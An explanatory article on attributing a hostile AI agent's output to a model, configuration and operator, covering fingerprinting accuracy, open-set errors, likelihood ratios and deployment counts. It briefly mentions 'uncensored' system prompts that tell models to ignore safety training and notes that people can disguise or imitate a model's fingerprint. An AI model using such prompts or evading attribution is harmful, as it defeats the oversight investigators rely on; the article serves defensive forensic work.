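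Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is at the other extreme. This form of fine-tuning takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights to add to them. Modarres and colleagues used it to adapt Llama and Qwen models, each with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems, then added the extra weights at seven strengths from 5% to 100%. Using one kind of feature at a time and averaging over all the strengths, they could tell the adapted Llama from the original about 58% to 60% of the time, and the adapted Qwen about 68% to 70%. Copies with neighbouring strengths were harder still to tell apart, at 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. An operator's light fine-tune may look almost the same as the public checkpoint, so a match to the public checkpoint does not rule out private changes.

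### When the true source is not on the list

In all of these tests, the true source was one of the candidates, which researchers call a closed-set test. Real investigations are nearly always open-set, meaning the source might be a model nobody thought to include.

A closed-set classifier has to pick a candidate because of how it turns scores into probabilities. It commonly uses the softmax formula, in which sᵢ is the score of candidate i:

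P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

The sum runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities always add up to 100%, and only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 9 and 8 give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Scores of −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, even though neither candidate fits well. "73% Qwen" therefore means that Qwen fits better than the alternatives, but it may still fit poorly. This is how an earlier classifier attributed most of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

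The remedy is to answer "unknown" when even the best candidate fits poorly, though this also rejects some correct matches. Hu and colleagues used 30 models to measure how often wrong matches were accepted and correct ones rejected. In each round, they stored reference answers for 24 of the models and treated the other six as missing.

| Rule for answering "unknown" | Missing models wrongly matched | Listed models wrongly called unknown | Listed models correctly matched |
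|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap's own detector | 53.0% | 47.6% | 43.0% |
| Simple distance limit, lenient | 83.5% | 5.0% | 83.0% |
| Learned rule, lenient | 52.2% | 3.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned rule, moderate | 35.5% | 7.3% | 84.8% |
| Learned rule, strict | 18.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

LLMmap, the eight-question tool from the previous section, was wrong about half the time in both directions. Hu and colleagues ran that comparison to promote their own method, and LLMmap might do better if someone else tested it. A simple distance limit let through more than four in five missing models, which is more worrying because an investigator is most likely to improvise that kind of check.

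The learned rule uses the nearest distance, the gap to the runner-up, and whether different prompts lead to the same candidate. To train it, Hu and colleagues repeatedly hid some of the known models and recorded what the best match looked like when the correct model was missing.

Suppose that in 30 of 100 investigations (an invented figure), the true source is missing from the list. With the lenient learned rule, investigators would report a match in about 83 cases, and 23 of those matches would be wrong. With the strict rule, they would report about 65 matches, and 9 would be wrong. The strict rule loses four or five correct matches but avoids about 14 false ones, which is worthwhile when a false match could lead to an accusation.

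The results are better when the investigator can choose the questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identified models from their answers to 30 multiple-choice questions, using 20 listed models and five unlisted ones. Its most lenient setting recognized 79.7% of samples from unlisted models as unlisted and correctly identified 98.6% of samples from listed models. The strictest setting recognized 94.5% of the unlisted samples but correctly identified only 89.8% of the listed ones.

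They also found that models missing from the list are harder to catch when the list is longer. At the lenient setting, the detection rate was 95.5% with five models on the list and 79.7% with 20. With more candidates, an unknown model is more likely to resemble one of them. A long list is still better, because it is more likely to include the true source, but the investigator has to measure the error rate again after adding candidates.

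A high score does not prove that the source is on the list. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a similar test with 27 image generators, ten of which were left off the list each time. Fine-tuned versions of listed models were the hardest to recognize as unlisted. Three other generators, including Midjourney 6 and DALL·E 3, mostly went undetected because the classifier assigned their images to listed generators with high confidence.

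Before relying on a match, an investigator can test how the method handles output from a model that isn't on its list. The investigator removes one model from the list at a time, runs that model's output through the method, and records which models the method names instead and with what scores. If it often names Qwen for output from other families, a match to Qwen is weaker evidence than its score suggests.

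### Derived and relabelled models

A private fine-tune is especially likely to be missing from the reference set, because only its owner can supply samples. At best, an investigator can identify the public model it came from.

In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested whether existing tools can identify a model's direct parent, using 22 models whose parent is publicly documented. These included versions trained to follow instructions, versions specialised for code or other tasks, and quantized copies. For each model, the tools ranked about 19 possible parents, including the true parent and its close relatives. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for five of the 22 models. Random ranking would do so for about one, so the tool found some signal, but it left the true parent out of its top three for 11 models.

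That test is harsh on LLMmap because its developers built it to identify model versions rather than parent models. Zeng and colleagues also tested it as a competitor to their own method. Still, the result shows that an investigator can't assume a tool will be as accurate on the descendants of familiar models as it is on the familiar models themselves.

Their own method, BReF, ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. It gives a model a multiple-choice question with four options and reads the probability the model assigns to each. It then makes a small change to the question, such as adding a space or replacing "choose" with "select", and reads the probabilities again. For each option, it calculates:

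log(probability after the change / probability before it)

If an option's probability rises from 40% to 50%, the result is log(1.25), or about 0.22. Thirteen small changes and four options give 52 numbers per question. For each pair of models, BReF selects the 25 of the 971 questions on which both models react most strongly, then checks whether their probabilities move in the same directions. A derived model may give different answers from its parent but still react to small changes in much the same way.

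The perfect score fell to 19 out of 22 with 100 questions instead of 25, and to between 18 and 20 when the answer options were shuffled. All the errors after shuffling were among Qwen models, the largest family in the test. The test never included a model whose true parent was missing from the list. The main limit is that BReF needs the model's probabilities for all four options. An agent that only sends messages does not provide them, so the method is useful mainly to an investigator who has obtained the operator's files or has unusually full access to the service.

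Zeng and colleagues found that telling model families apart is much easier than identifying a model's exact parent. With 25 randomly chosen questions, the method distinguished parents from unrelated models almost perfectly, but it ranked the right parent first in an average of only 18 of 22 cases. When a developer reports excellent separation between families, a reviewer should also ask how the method ranks related models.

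A product's name sometimes doesn't show which model family it belongs to. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi after users spotted references to it and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes extensive further training on code and programming tasks.

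How much of Composer 2 comes from Kimi is less clear. Cursor employee Lee Robinson put the share from Kimi, the base model, at about a quarter. eWeek reports this as a quarter of the computing used for the final model, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports it as a quarter of the pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Neither figure measures how similar the two models' fingerprints are.

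An investigator who relied on product names would have wrongly listed Composer 2 as a separate family, and might have done the same with the Palmyra model that Bruckner could not distinguish from Qwen. This matters because an agent whose output resembles Kimi K2.5 could be using a modified version that a company sells under another name, and that company may have account records.

The signs of a derived model are indirect. Several members of one family may appear near the top of the ranking, but none matches as closely as a model normally matches its own reference samples. Or one type of evidence, such as word choice, may point to a different family from another, such as answers to random-number requests. Neither pattern proves that the model was derived from another. Zeng and colleagues advise combining a similarity score with human review, release dates, the model's licence and published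 records of its origins.

### Thresholds that fail on new cases

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, gives an unusually clear example of a threshold that looked perfect and then failed.

Many hosted services report how many tokens each request contained. If two models split text into tokens the same way, their counts should differ only by a fixed amount, which comes from hidden instructions the service adds to every request. Suppose one service reports 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts, and another reports 19, 27 and 38. The difference is 7 each time. Chen's score is the share of texts that have the most common difference, so these two services score 1. If the last count were 40, they would score two thirds.

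Chen collected 24 pairs of services, half from the same model family and half from different ones, and tested each pair three times with 30 texts. Chen used 12 of the pairs to set the threshold. Among these, every same-family pair had an average score of at least 0.79 and every different-family pair had one of at most 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated them without error. Chen then applied this threshold unchanged to the other 12 pairs.

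Only six of those 12 pairs gave usable results. For the rest, services limited the number of requests, blocked access under the account's data settings or left out the token counts. In four of the six usable pairs, both models came from the same family, and the test recognised two of these pairs, a sensitivity of 50%. It missed a pair of Qwen3.8 models, which scored 0.54, and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models, which scored 0.43. It correctly rejected the other two usable pairs, in which the models came from different families.

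According to Chen, the test measured the wrong thing. Token counts can show that two services split and package text the same way, but models in one family don't always do so. The first 12 pairs happened to include no family whose models differed enough to expose the problem, and more pairs of the same kind would not have exposed it either.

Chen kept the unusable results separate from the negative ones. Four of the six unusable pairs paired models from different families. If Chen had scored every failed measurement as "different", the test would have appeared to reject all six different-family pairs correctly, although it had measured only two of them. Likewise, if an agent stops replying halfway through an investigator's test, the accurate result is "no usable comparison", not "no match".

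Even a flawless result means little when the test is small. Chen's 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%. For the two different-family pairs, both correct, it runs from 34% to 100%. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of this type of interval is:

n / (n + 3.84)

If a method succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate still extends down to 84%. Raising that lower end to 95% takes 73 successes in a row. A report that a method "made no errors" should therefore include the number of trials.

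An investigator can also use a threshold to decide when to withhold an answer. In a test with 30 candidates, Hu and colleagues set their method to give no answer when the gap between the two best candidates was too small or the best one was too distant. When it answered 86% of the queries, 3.1% of its answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 0.6% when it answered 72%, and to zero when it answered about half. The true source was always on the list in this test, so the method would probably make more errors in a real investigation, where the source may be missing.

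A threshold needs a fresh test before it is used under new conditions. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers, for example, fell to roughly chance performance when the harness changed. The investigator should set the threshold, then test it on samples that were not used to choose it and that come from the same harness and the same kind of task as the agent's output. If the threshold fails and the investigator adjusts it, the next test needs new samples, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.

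### Wording the result

Hu and colleagues warn that a false match can damage reputations and have legal consequences, especially when the true model was missing from the list. For any use with serious consequences, they call for supporting documents or evidence from the weights, a measured level of uncertainty, and a way for the people concerned to contest the result. These safeguards depend on a report detailed enough for someone else to check.

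The report should state the level of the match first, since readers may remember only the first sentence. It should also give the sample size and separate error rates for listed and unlisted models, expressed as counts so that readers can see how small the tests were. Error rates measured on ordinary output do not cover cases where people disguise a model's fingerprint or imitate another model's, which they can do.

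The following wording continues the example of the agent that sends messages to a company's support desk. All the figures are invented.

> The agent's answers are consistent with a model from the Qwen family, but the evidence does not establish which one. The examiner collected 500 answers from the agent, 50 to each of ten one-word requests, and compared them with answers from 40 checkpoints in 11 families. The annex lists the checkpoints and their settings. The nearest candidate was Qwen3.6-27B, at a distance of 0.16. Another Qwen checkpoint was at 0.18, and the nearest model from a different family was at 0.37. Before testing the method, the examiner had decided to report any distance above 0.25 as "unknown". In tests on 200 new samples from the listed models, the method identified the right family for 184 and the right checkpoint for 126. In tests on 60 samples from unlisted models, it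 returned "unknown" for 45 and wrongly matched 15 to a listed model, including four to Qwen. The source could be a modified copy of a Qwen model, a product built on one, or a model that the examiner did not test. The agent's system prompt and settings are unknown, and the error rates may be higher under conditions the tests did not include. This comparison provides no evidence about who ran the agent.

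## Counting who else could have produced the same output

Even if an investigator's comparison has no errors and the agent that wrote to the support desk certainly ran on Qwen3.6-27B, how strongly this counts against the woman who rents a server for her Qwen agent depends on how many other people run the same files. Better fingerprinting can't change that number.

### The likelihood ratio between two operators

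Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and a ratio of 1 means it favours neither.

Let E be the agent's output, C its configuration, and T everything it received as input, including its tasks, the web pages it read and its own saved notes. For two suspected operators, A and B, the likelihood ratio is:

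LR = P(E | A) / P(E | B)

An operator doesn't write the agent's text. She chooses the configuration and the tasks, and the software produces the output from those. Once the investigator has taken C and T into account, the operator's identity makes no further difference to the probability of the output:

P(E | operator, C, T) = P(E | C, T)

If A and B both run configuration C on tasks T, the top and bottom of the ratio are the same number:

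LR = P(E | C, T) / P(E | C, T) = 1

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An investigator who thought A was twice as likely as B, perhaps because A had threatened the company, should still think so after reading everything the agent wrote.

This is also why collecting more text doesn't help. When each message has a ratio of exactly 1, a million messages still give a ratio of 1. If each message favoured A by a ratio of 1.1, a hundred independent messages would favour A by about 13,800 to 1.

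### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that both operators run the same configuration, but most pairs of operators have configurations that differ in some detail, such as the length of the system prompt or the tools provided. An investigator who can detect the difference can sometimes tell the two operators apart, so system prompts are worth comparing.

Still, strangers often have very similar configurations because they accept the defaults. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a joint survey with the internet-scanning company Censys of computers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. The survey found models in the same 4-bit format on 48% of these computers. At least 201 used standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety training.

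Companies have a good reason to make sure their copies of a model match everyone else's, because a copy that differs may have been tampered with. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice two files with the same hash are identical. The weights in a file that passes this check therefore can't distinguish DoorDash from anyone else running the same file.

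The hardware and software that run the model can also affect its output. At a temperature of 0, a model should give the same answer to the same question every time. In Bruckner's study, models did so on 90.4% of the test requests when one provider served them, but on only 84.5% when the answers came from several providers. In the most extreme case, copies of a small Llama model at two providers, Cloudflare and Parasail, were 0.716 apart, much further than two different models usually are. An investigator might therefore be able to tell a Cloudflare customer from a Parasail customer. But the likelihood ratio between two customers of the same provider would still be 1.

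Operators may also give their agents different tasks. Suppose the agent spent a week demanding a refund for a particular customer. If the investigator thinks there was a 10% chance that A would set an agent that task and a 1% chance that B would, the ratio is 10 in favour of A. That evidence comes from the investigator's judgement about motives, which didn't require knowing which model wrote the messages.

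Finally, an operator may affect the output directly by editing the agent's messages, choosing the best of five drafts or typing some of the replies. These contributions can be evidence about the operator, but a model fingerprint is the wrong tool for studying them.

### A worked example with 10,000 deployments

The investigator traces network addresses in the support desk's logs to a platform that rents out servers. The platform hosts 10,000 deployments, of which 3,000 run Qwen models. The investigator is certain that one of those 3,000 sent the messages, but doesn't know which of the 10,000 run Qwen. The platform lets the investigator put test questions to all of them. The test correctly flags 95% of the Qwen deployments and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are invented.

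The expected number of matches is:

- 3,000 × 0.95 = 2,850 deployments that run Qwen
- 7,000 × 0.02 = 140 deployments that don't

That makes 2,990 matches. There is a 95% chance that the source is among them, since the test misses one Qwen deployment in 20. If the investigator has no other reason to suspect one deployment over another, each match has a 0.95 / 2,990 chance of being the source, or about 1 in 3,150.

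The woman's deployment is one of the matches, so the chance that it sent the messages is about 0.032%. A perfect test would match exactly 3,000 deployments, including the source. The chance that hers was the source would then be 1 in 3,000, or about 0.033%, so removing every error from the test would hardly change the case against her.

The likelihood ratio shows why. It compares the chance of a match if her deployment is the source with the chance of a match for a deployment picked at random from the platform. If s is the share of Qwen deployments the test catches, p the share of other deployments it wrongly flags, and f the share of all deployments that run Qwen, the ratio is very nearly:

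LR = s / (f × s + (1 − f) × p)

With these numbers, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.299, or about 3.2. A perfect test, with s = 1 and p = 0, would give 1 / f, or about 3.3. So the family's share of the platform limits how high the ratio can go, and this test is already close to that limit.

Accuracy matters far more when the model is rare. The next table uses the same error rates but varies how many of the 10,000 deployments run the model.

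| Deployments running the model | Expected matches | Chance that a match is the source | Chance with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,990 | 1 in 3,150 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100 | 293 | 1 in 308 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 209 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 | 201 | 1 in 212 | Certain |

Nearly all the matches in the bottom row are mistakes, so a perfect test would remove them and identify the operator. It would not do so in the top row, which has thousands of matches, nearly all of them correct.

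The maximum ratio for a real population can be just as low. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 175,108 computers running Ollama, and 40,694 of them had both Llama and Qwen2 models, so at least 23% had a Qwen2 model. If an investigator knew only that an agent came from one of these computers, even a perfect test for Qwen2 would give a ratio of at most 4.3.

The calculation also assumes that all the deployments are equally likely to be the source before the fingerprint is considered, which is rarely quite right. In the same survey, about 13% of the computers accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings, while 36% appeared only once. A deployment that was offline when the agent sent its messages is not a candidate. If the addresses in the log belong to a relay that somebody else was using, the true source may not be on the platform, which makes every deployment there less likely to be the source.

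### The prosecutor's fallacy

The chance that the woman is responsible is about 0.03%. A manager who reads that her deployment matched, and that the test wrongly flags only 2% of other deployments, mistakenly concludes that the chance is 98%.

This mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which means mistaking the probability that an innocent person would match for the probability that a person who matches is innocent. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named it in a 1987 article on statistical evidence in criminal trials.

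The manager also started from the wrong probability. The 2% excludes deployments that run Qwen, which account for most of the innocent matches. With those included, about 30% of the uninvolved deployments on the platform match. The chance that the woman is innocent is a different figure, above 99.9%, because at most one of the 2,990 matching deployments sent the messages.

Thompson and Schumann also described the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy. Her lawyer might make it by arguing that the match is irrelevant because nearly 3,000 deployments match. The match makes her about three times as likely to be the source as she was before the test, which can matter once there is other evidence. Suppose that only 20 of the platform's deployments belong to people who had ever dealt with the company, and that the investigator has good reason to think one of them is the source. Before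 the test, the woman's chance is 1 in 20. After the match, it is about 1 in 7, provided that the company's customers are no more likely than anyone else to run Qwen.

A report can help prevent both mistakes by including how many other deployments would match. "This deployment matches, as would about 3,000 others on the platform" is hard to misread. Readers given the true statement "The test is 98% accurate on other models" could easily repeat the manager's error.

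### Three populations of possible sources

In the example, the platform limits the number of candidates. Without such a limit, an investigator has to consider everyone who could have run the model, which depends mainly on who has the weights.

| Kind of model | Who could have produced the output | Where reference samples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware, or an account with a company that runs one | The published files |
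| Hosted model | The provider, its customers, and people who buy or borrow access from them | The provider's own service |
| Unreleased model | The laboratory, anyone it has given access to, or somebody who stole the weights | Usually only the laboratory |

### How many people run public weights

Nobody has counted the people who run open-weight models, but download figures show how widely the files have spread. Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, as Rai reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (August 2026). Hugging Face's figures for 2026 to that point were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

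Download counts only roughly indicate how many people have a model, because an automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts, and a company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers. To compensate for the weaknesses of any one measure, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combines downloads with the number of derivative models and each model's share of actual use.

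Alibaba says there are more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 40,000 in seven months, far more than any investigator could add to a reference set. Private derivatives would add to that number.

Internet scans count computers instead of files, but the totals vary widely with the method. The SentinelLABS survey's figure of 175,108 machines across 130 countries is a running total from 293 days of scanning, and only about 23,000 of them appeared regularly. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, found just over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026 with a single search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices. Cisco's security researchers had found 1,139 with the same search seven months earlier. Some of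 that increase probably comes from improvements to Shodan.

These scans find only machines that accept connections from the public internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the totals would not include a careful operator's server. The scans are best read as evidence that the population is large and spread across many countries.

The owner of an exposed machine may also not be the person using it. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of access by outsiders on 4,209 of them (54.8%), such as models the owner was unlikely to have installed. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who can reach an open server can use its models or load new ones. An investigator who traced an agent to one of these machines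 might find that the owner didn't know about the agent.

Many people also use the same harnesses. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 internet addresses with exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, first included a control panel in its 5 January 2026 release, and by 7 April Censys could see 85,478 of these panels. So identifying both the model and the harness could still leave tens of thousands of candidates.

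The share of people using each model family depends heavily on where the investigator looks. Qwen is far ahead in downloads, but Llama was the most common family in the SentinelLABS survey. *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026) reports that Qwen had overtaken Llama by March 2026 on Runpod, which rents graphics chips to more than 500,000 developers. Neither family had a model in OpenRouter's top five in July, when the leading models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). An investigator estimating f, the family's share, should use its share in the group the agent probably came from, because a worldwide average could be very wrong.

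Inaccurate labels can also make these counts wrong. In an audit Bruckner cites, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced output that did not match the published weights. If a platform's records list 3,000 Qwen deployments, the number running unmodified Qwen models may be different.

### Open weights inside companies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November 2026 on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Both startups and Fortune 500 companies have adopted these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough, according to the summary of the findings in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees looked most closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

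The report treats the trend as a security threat and urges Congress to act, so its warnings warrant some caution. But its finding that much of this use is hard to track fits the other evidence, including Cursor's failure to mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. Uren notes that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run models on their own servers.

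The possible sources therefore include ordinary businesses, some of which may not know which model is inside a product they bought. The committees recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models that a product contains. Such lists could help an investigator work out which products run a given model, but an attacker is unlikely to supply one.

The report also includes a good example of how little a model match can establish. In late September and early October 2026, somebody breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China together with a DeepSeek model. An investigator who knows this can learn a lot about how the attack worked, but because anyone can download the tool and the model, their Chinese origin is poor evidence that the attacker was Chinese.

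An attack's skill has become weaker evidence that the attacker did not use an open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models had reached a level of hacking ability that closed models reached four to seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In September 2026, an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Investigators can therefore rule out open-weight models on skill alone only for a short time after a new closed model appears.

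The number of possible sources is also unlikely to shrink once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can share and modify copies on private systems and the developer can't recall them. With a hosted model, the provider can retire it or block a customer.

### Hosted models

A match to a hosted model may leave as many possible users as a match to public weights. If ten million customers use the same model with the same settings, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. With a hosted model, though, an investigator can ask the provider, which has a list of accounts and may have logs of what each one did.

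The accounts may not belong to the people who use them. The House report describes federal investigations that found Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect output from American models. A reseller can also put many customers' requests through one account. The provider then sees a single customer, and the investigator has to ask the reseller who sent the requests, which may be impossible to learn if the reseller keeps no records.

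### Unreleased models

When only one laboratory has a model, a correct match rules out nearly everyone else. But the match has to be extremely reliable, because the output could have come from so many other models.

Suppose one of the platform's 10,000 deployments runs weights stolen from a laboratory, and the investigator uses a test with the same error rates as before. The test flags about 200 deployments, nearly all of them wrongly. For a match to be more likely right than wrong, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to below about 1 in 10,500. With the confidence interval Chen used, an examiner would need roughly 40,000 tests on other models without one false match to show that the rate was that low. Even Bruckner's full set of comparisons between different models was smaller than that, and its comparisons were not independent because they reused the same models many times.

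Getting a reference sample is even harder when a laboratory uses a model only internally, because outsiders normally cannot query it. The laboratory would have to supply the samples or make the comparison itself, even though it might be the main suspect. Without samples, outside investigators can usually get no better result than "unknown". They may instead get a match to one of the laboratory's released models, which would wrongly direct attention to the laboratory's customers.

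Outsiders can sometimes make the comparison later, if the laboratory releases the model, so the agent's original output is worth keeping even when nothing on the current list fits. The possible sources are still limited to those who had access when the agent produced the output, whoever gains access later. This group can change quickly. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later that month. Text that Kimi K3 wrote before the weights came out must have come from Moonshot, somebody using its service, or somebody who had obtained the weights early. Text written after the release could also have come from anyone with the hardware to run the model.

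Even a perfect match can't show whether a model is being run by the laboratory that made it or by someone who stole it. Stealing a copy leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may not know that someone else has the weights. An investigator would have to look for evidence of the theft, or for records of where the system was running.

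## Narrowing a match from the model to one configuration

An investigator who stops at the model family ignores evidence, because everyone who runs a model also configures it. The woman in the example wrote a system prompt, picked a temperature, chose a harness and perhaps fine-tuned her copy. If those choices show up in an agent's behaviour, the investigator only has to compare her with people who made the same choices, rather than with everyone who runs Qwen.

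The argument is strong mainly because each choice multiplies the number of possible configurations, so the woman's combination can be rare even if none of her choices is unusual. Suppose every operator makes ten such choices, each between two equally popular options, and no choice affects another. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible configurations, and the 3,000 Qwen deployments on the platform would average about three per configuration.

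This reasoning fails if the choices leave no readable trace or if most operators choose alike. Research on whether the choices leave readable traces is fairly encouraging, but operators tend to choose alike, which is the more serious problem.

### Random sequences as a trace of the settings

FLIPS, the method that Richardeau and colleagues designed for regulators, is meant to identify a whole configuration at once. The tester picks two word fragments, such as "car" and "sun", and asks the model for 500 symbols drawn at random from that pair. A program then turns the answer into zeros and ones, so that "carsunsuncar" becomes 0110.

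Next, the program calculates 57 statistics for each sequence. Of these, 31 come from a set of tests that the US standards agency NIST published for checking random number generators. They measure properties such as the balance between zeros and ones and the length of the longest run of ones. Another 25 describe how each symbol depends on the symbols before it and how the sequence begins, and the last is the sequence's length.

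A classifier learns from about 300 sequences per known configuration. Given sequences from an unknown system, it first predicts which model generated them and then selects one of that model's configurations. For each sequence, it estimates the probability of each configuration. It then adds up each configuration's log probabilities across all the sequences and picks the configuration with the highest total.

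FLIPS relies on the same weakness as the random-number tests. For most pairs of fragments, one option was more than twice as likely as the other at more than three quarters of the steps. Changing the prompt, temperature or precision changes these probabilities, and therefore the sequence.

FLIPS identified the right one of its 237 configurations 60% of the time with eight sequences, 77% with 32 and 83% with 64. LLMmap, retrained on the same configurations, never got above 33%. This is unsurprising because LLMmap was designed to ignore system prompts and settings.

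FLIPS almost never got the base model wrong and rarely got the temperature wrong. It was least accurate on the system prompt, which it misidentified a quarter as often as random guessing would. A prompt telling the model to act as an "evil trusted confidant" was easy to recognise, at 86%. Two prompts that differed only in whether they described the user as conservative or liberal were much harder, at 57% and 55%. This is a problem for an investigator, because the system prompt is the part of a configuration that an operator is most likely to have written personally.

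A data leak inflated the 96% accuracy that the paper's first version reported from eight sequences. Some of the NIST tests return no value for some sequences, and the code had filled each gap with the average for the configuration that produced the sequence. The training and test data for a configuration therefore shared a number that helped identify it. Without the leak, the original method scored 25%. Researchers at another laboratory reported the error, and Richardeau and colleagues corrected the results and improved the method.

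All of these figures hold only if the configuration is on the list. When Richardeau and colleagues left out 10% of the configurations, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from the missing ones as unknown (recall). Only 23% of the samples it flagged came from missing configurations (precision). In a batch of 1,000 samples, about 96 would come from missing configurations. FLIPS would flag about 39 of those, miss the other 57, and wrongly flag about 133 samples from configurations on the list.

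Most of the difficulty comes from configurations that closely resemble known ones. For 91% of the samples from missing configurations, the closest known configuration differed in only one respect, such as the system prompt. A familiar model running at an ordinary temperature with a private system prompt is an example of this.

FLIPS therefore suits regulators better than investigators. Richardeau and colleagues assume an honest operator and compare the method to licence plates, which criminals can forge but which work for most traffic. An investigator dealing with a hostile agent can't assume the operator is honest and has no list that includes the operator's prompt. The agent might also generate its random sequence with a code tool, and an outsider might see only the reply, not the code.

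### Comparing two conversations

Nobody can list every system prompt in use, but an investigator can often collect conversations with two agents and test whether the same configuration produced both sets. This test doesn't require knowing what the configuration is.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this idea on a large scale in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. They combined six base models with 40 system prompts. Half of the prompts described different characters, such as a concise assistant or a motivational coach, and the rest were rewrites of five of those. A "detective" agent then held ordinary conversations with each combination on 70 topics, such as booking a flight or persuading a friend to go hiking. It asked no trick questions because a scammer watching the conversation might notice them. This produced 240,000 transcripts, each with a known model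 and prompt.

The base model was easy to identify. A classifier using word counts, short runs of characters and habits such as punctuation was 98% accurate among the six models. It even distinguished the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS about 95% of the time. However, the classifier only had to choose among six models, and it had plenty of training conversations from each.

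Identifying the system prompt from a known list was harder. With two candidate prompts, the classifier's average accuracy was between 78% and 97%, depending on the base model. With 20, the better of two classifiers was right between 20% and 63% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The classifier could nearly always distinguish a prompt from a two-sentence summary of it, but accuracy fell below 80% for a paraphrase. Two strangers who use slightly different versions of one prompt may therefore look like a single operator.

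For prompts that aren't on any list, White and colleagues trained a cross-encoder, a network that reads two texts together and gives the pair a single score. A high score means the two conversations probably came from the same agent. They trained it on pairs involving 15 of the prompts and tested it on pairs involving five others. In the main test, the two agents in a "different" pair always ran the same base model, so only their prompts could distinguish them.

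They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random pair of conversations from the same agent scores higher than a random pair from different agents. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The cross-encoder's AUC was 0.77 with one conversation from each agent, about 0.83 with five and 0.94 with 50.

The score held up fairly well under changed conditions. It was 0.75 on three base models that had not appeared in training. In a smaller experiment with one target model, having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by about 0.10, and combining ten conversations brought it back up to 0.94. This is better than most text classifiers do on paraphrased text, probably because a system prompt affects what an agent talks about as well as how it words things.

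An investigator can't work out from an AUC how many errors to expect at a particular threshold. White and colleagues' appendix lists thresholds, but they vary a great deal. With ten conversations per agent, one set catches 89% of true matches and wrongly flags 5% of non-matches, while another catches only 37% and wrongly flags 4%. The appendix does not explain the gap. Anyone using the method would have to measure these rates again.

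### Can this link scams to one criminal group?

White and colleagues also tried the cross-encoder on real conversations, including some with the chat assistants of five airlines. After they removed the airlines' names, randomised destinations and dropped the opening exchange, the AUC was 0.87 for one conversation and 0.93 for 50.

The other conversations were between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. There were 471 pairs of conversations with the same account and 471 pairs with different accounts. The AUC was 0.96 on the raw text, but much of that came from scammers repeating the same message. With repeated messages removed, it was 0.81. The paper's introduction gives 0.87 for these conversations, so the lower figure from the stricter test is safer to use.

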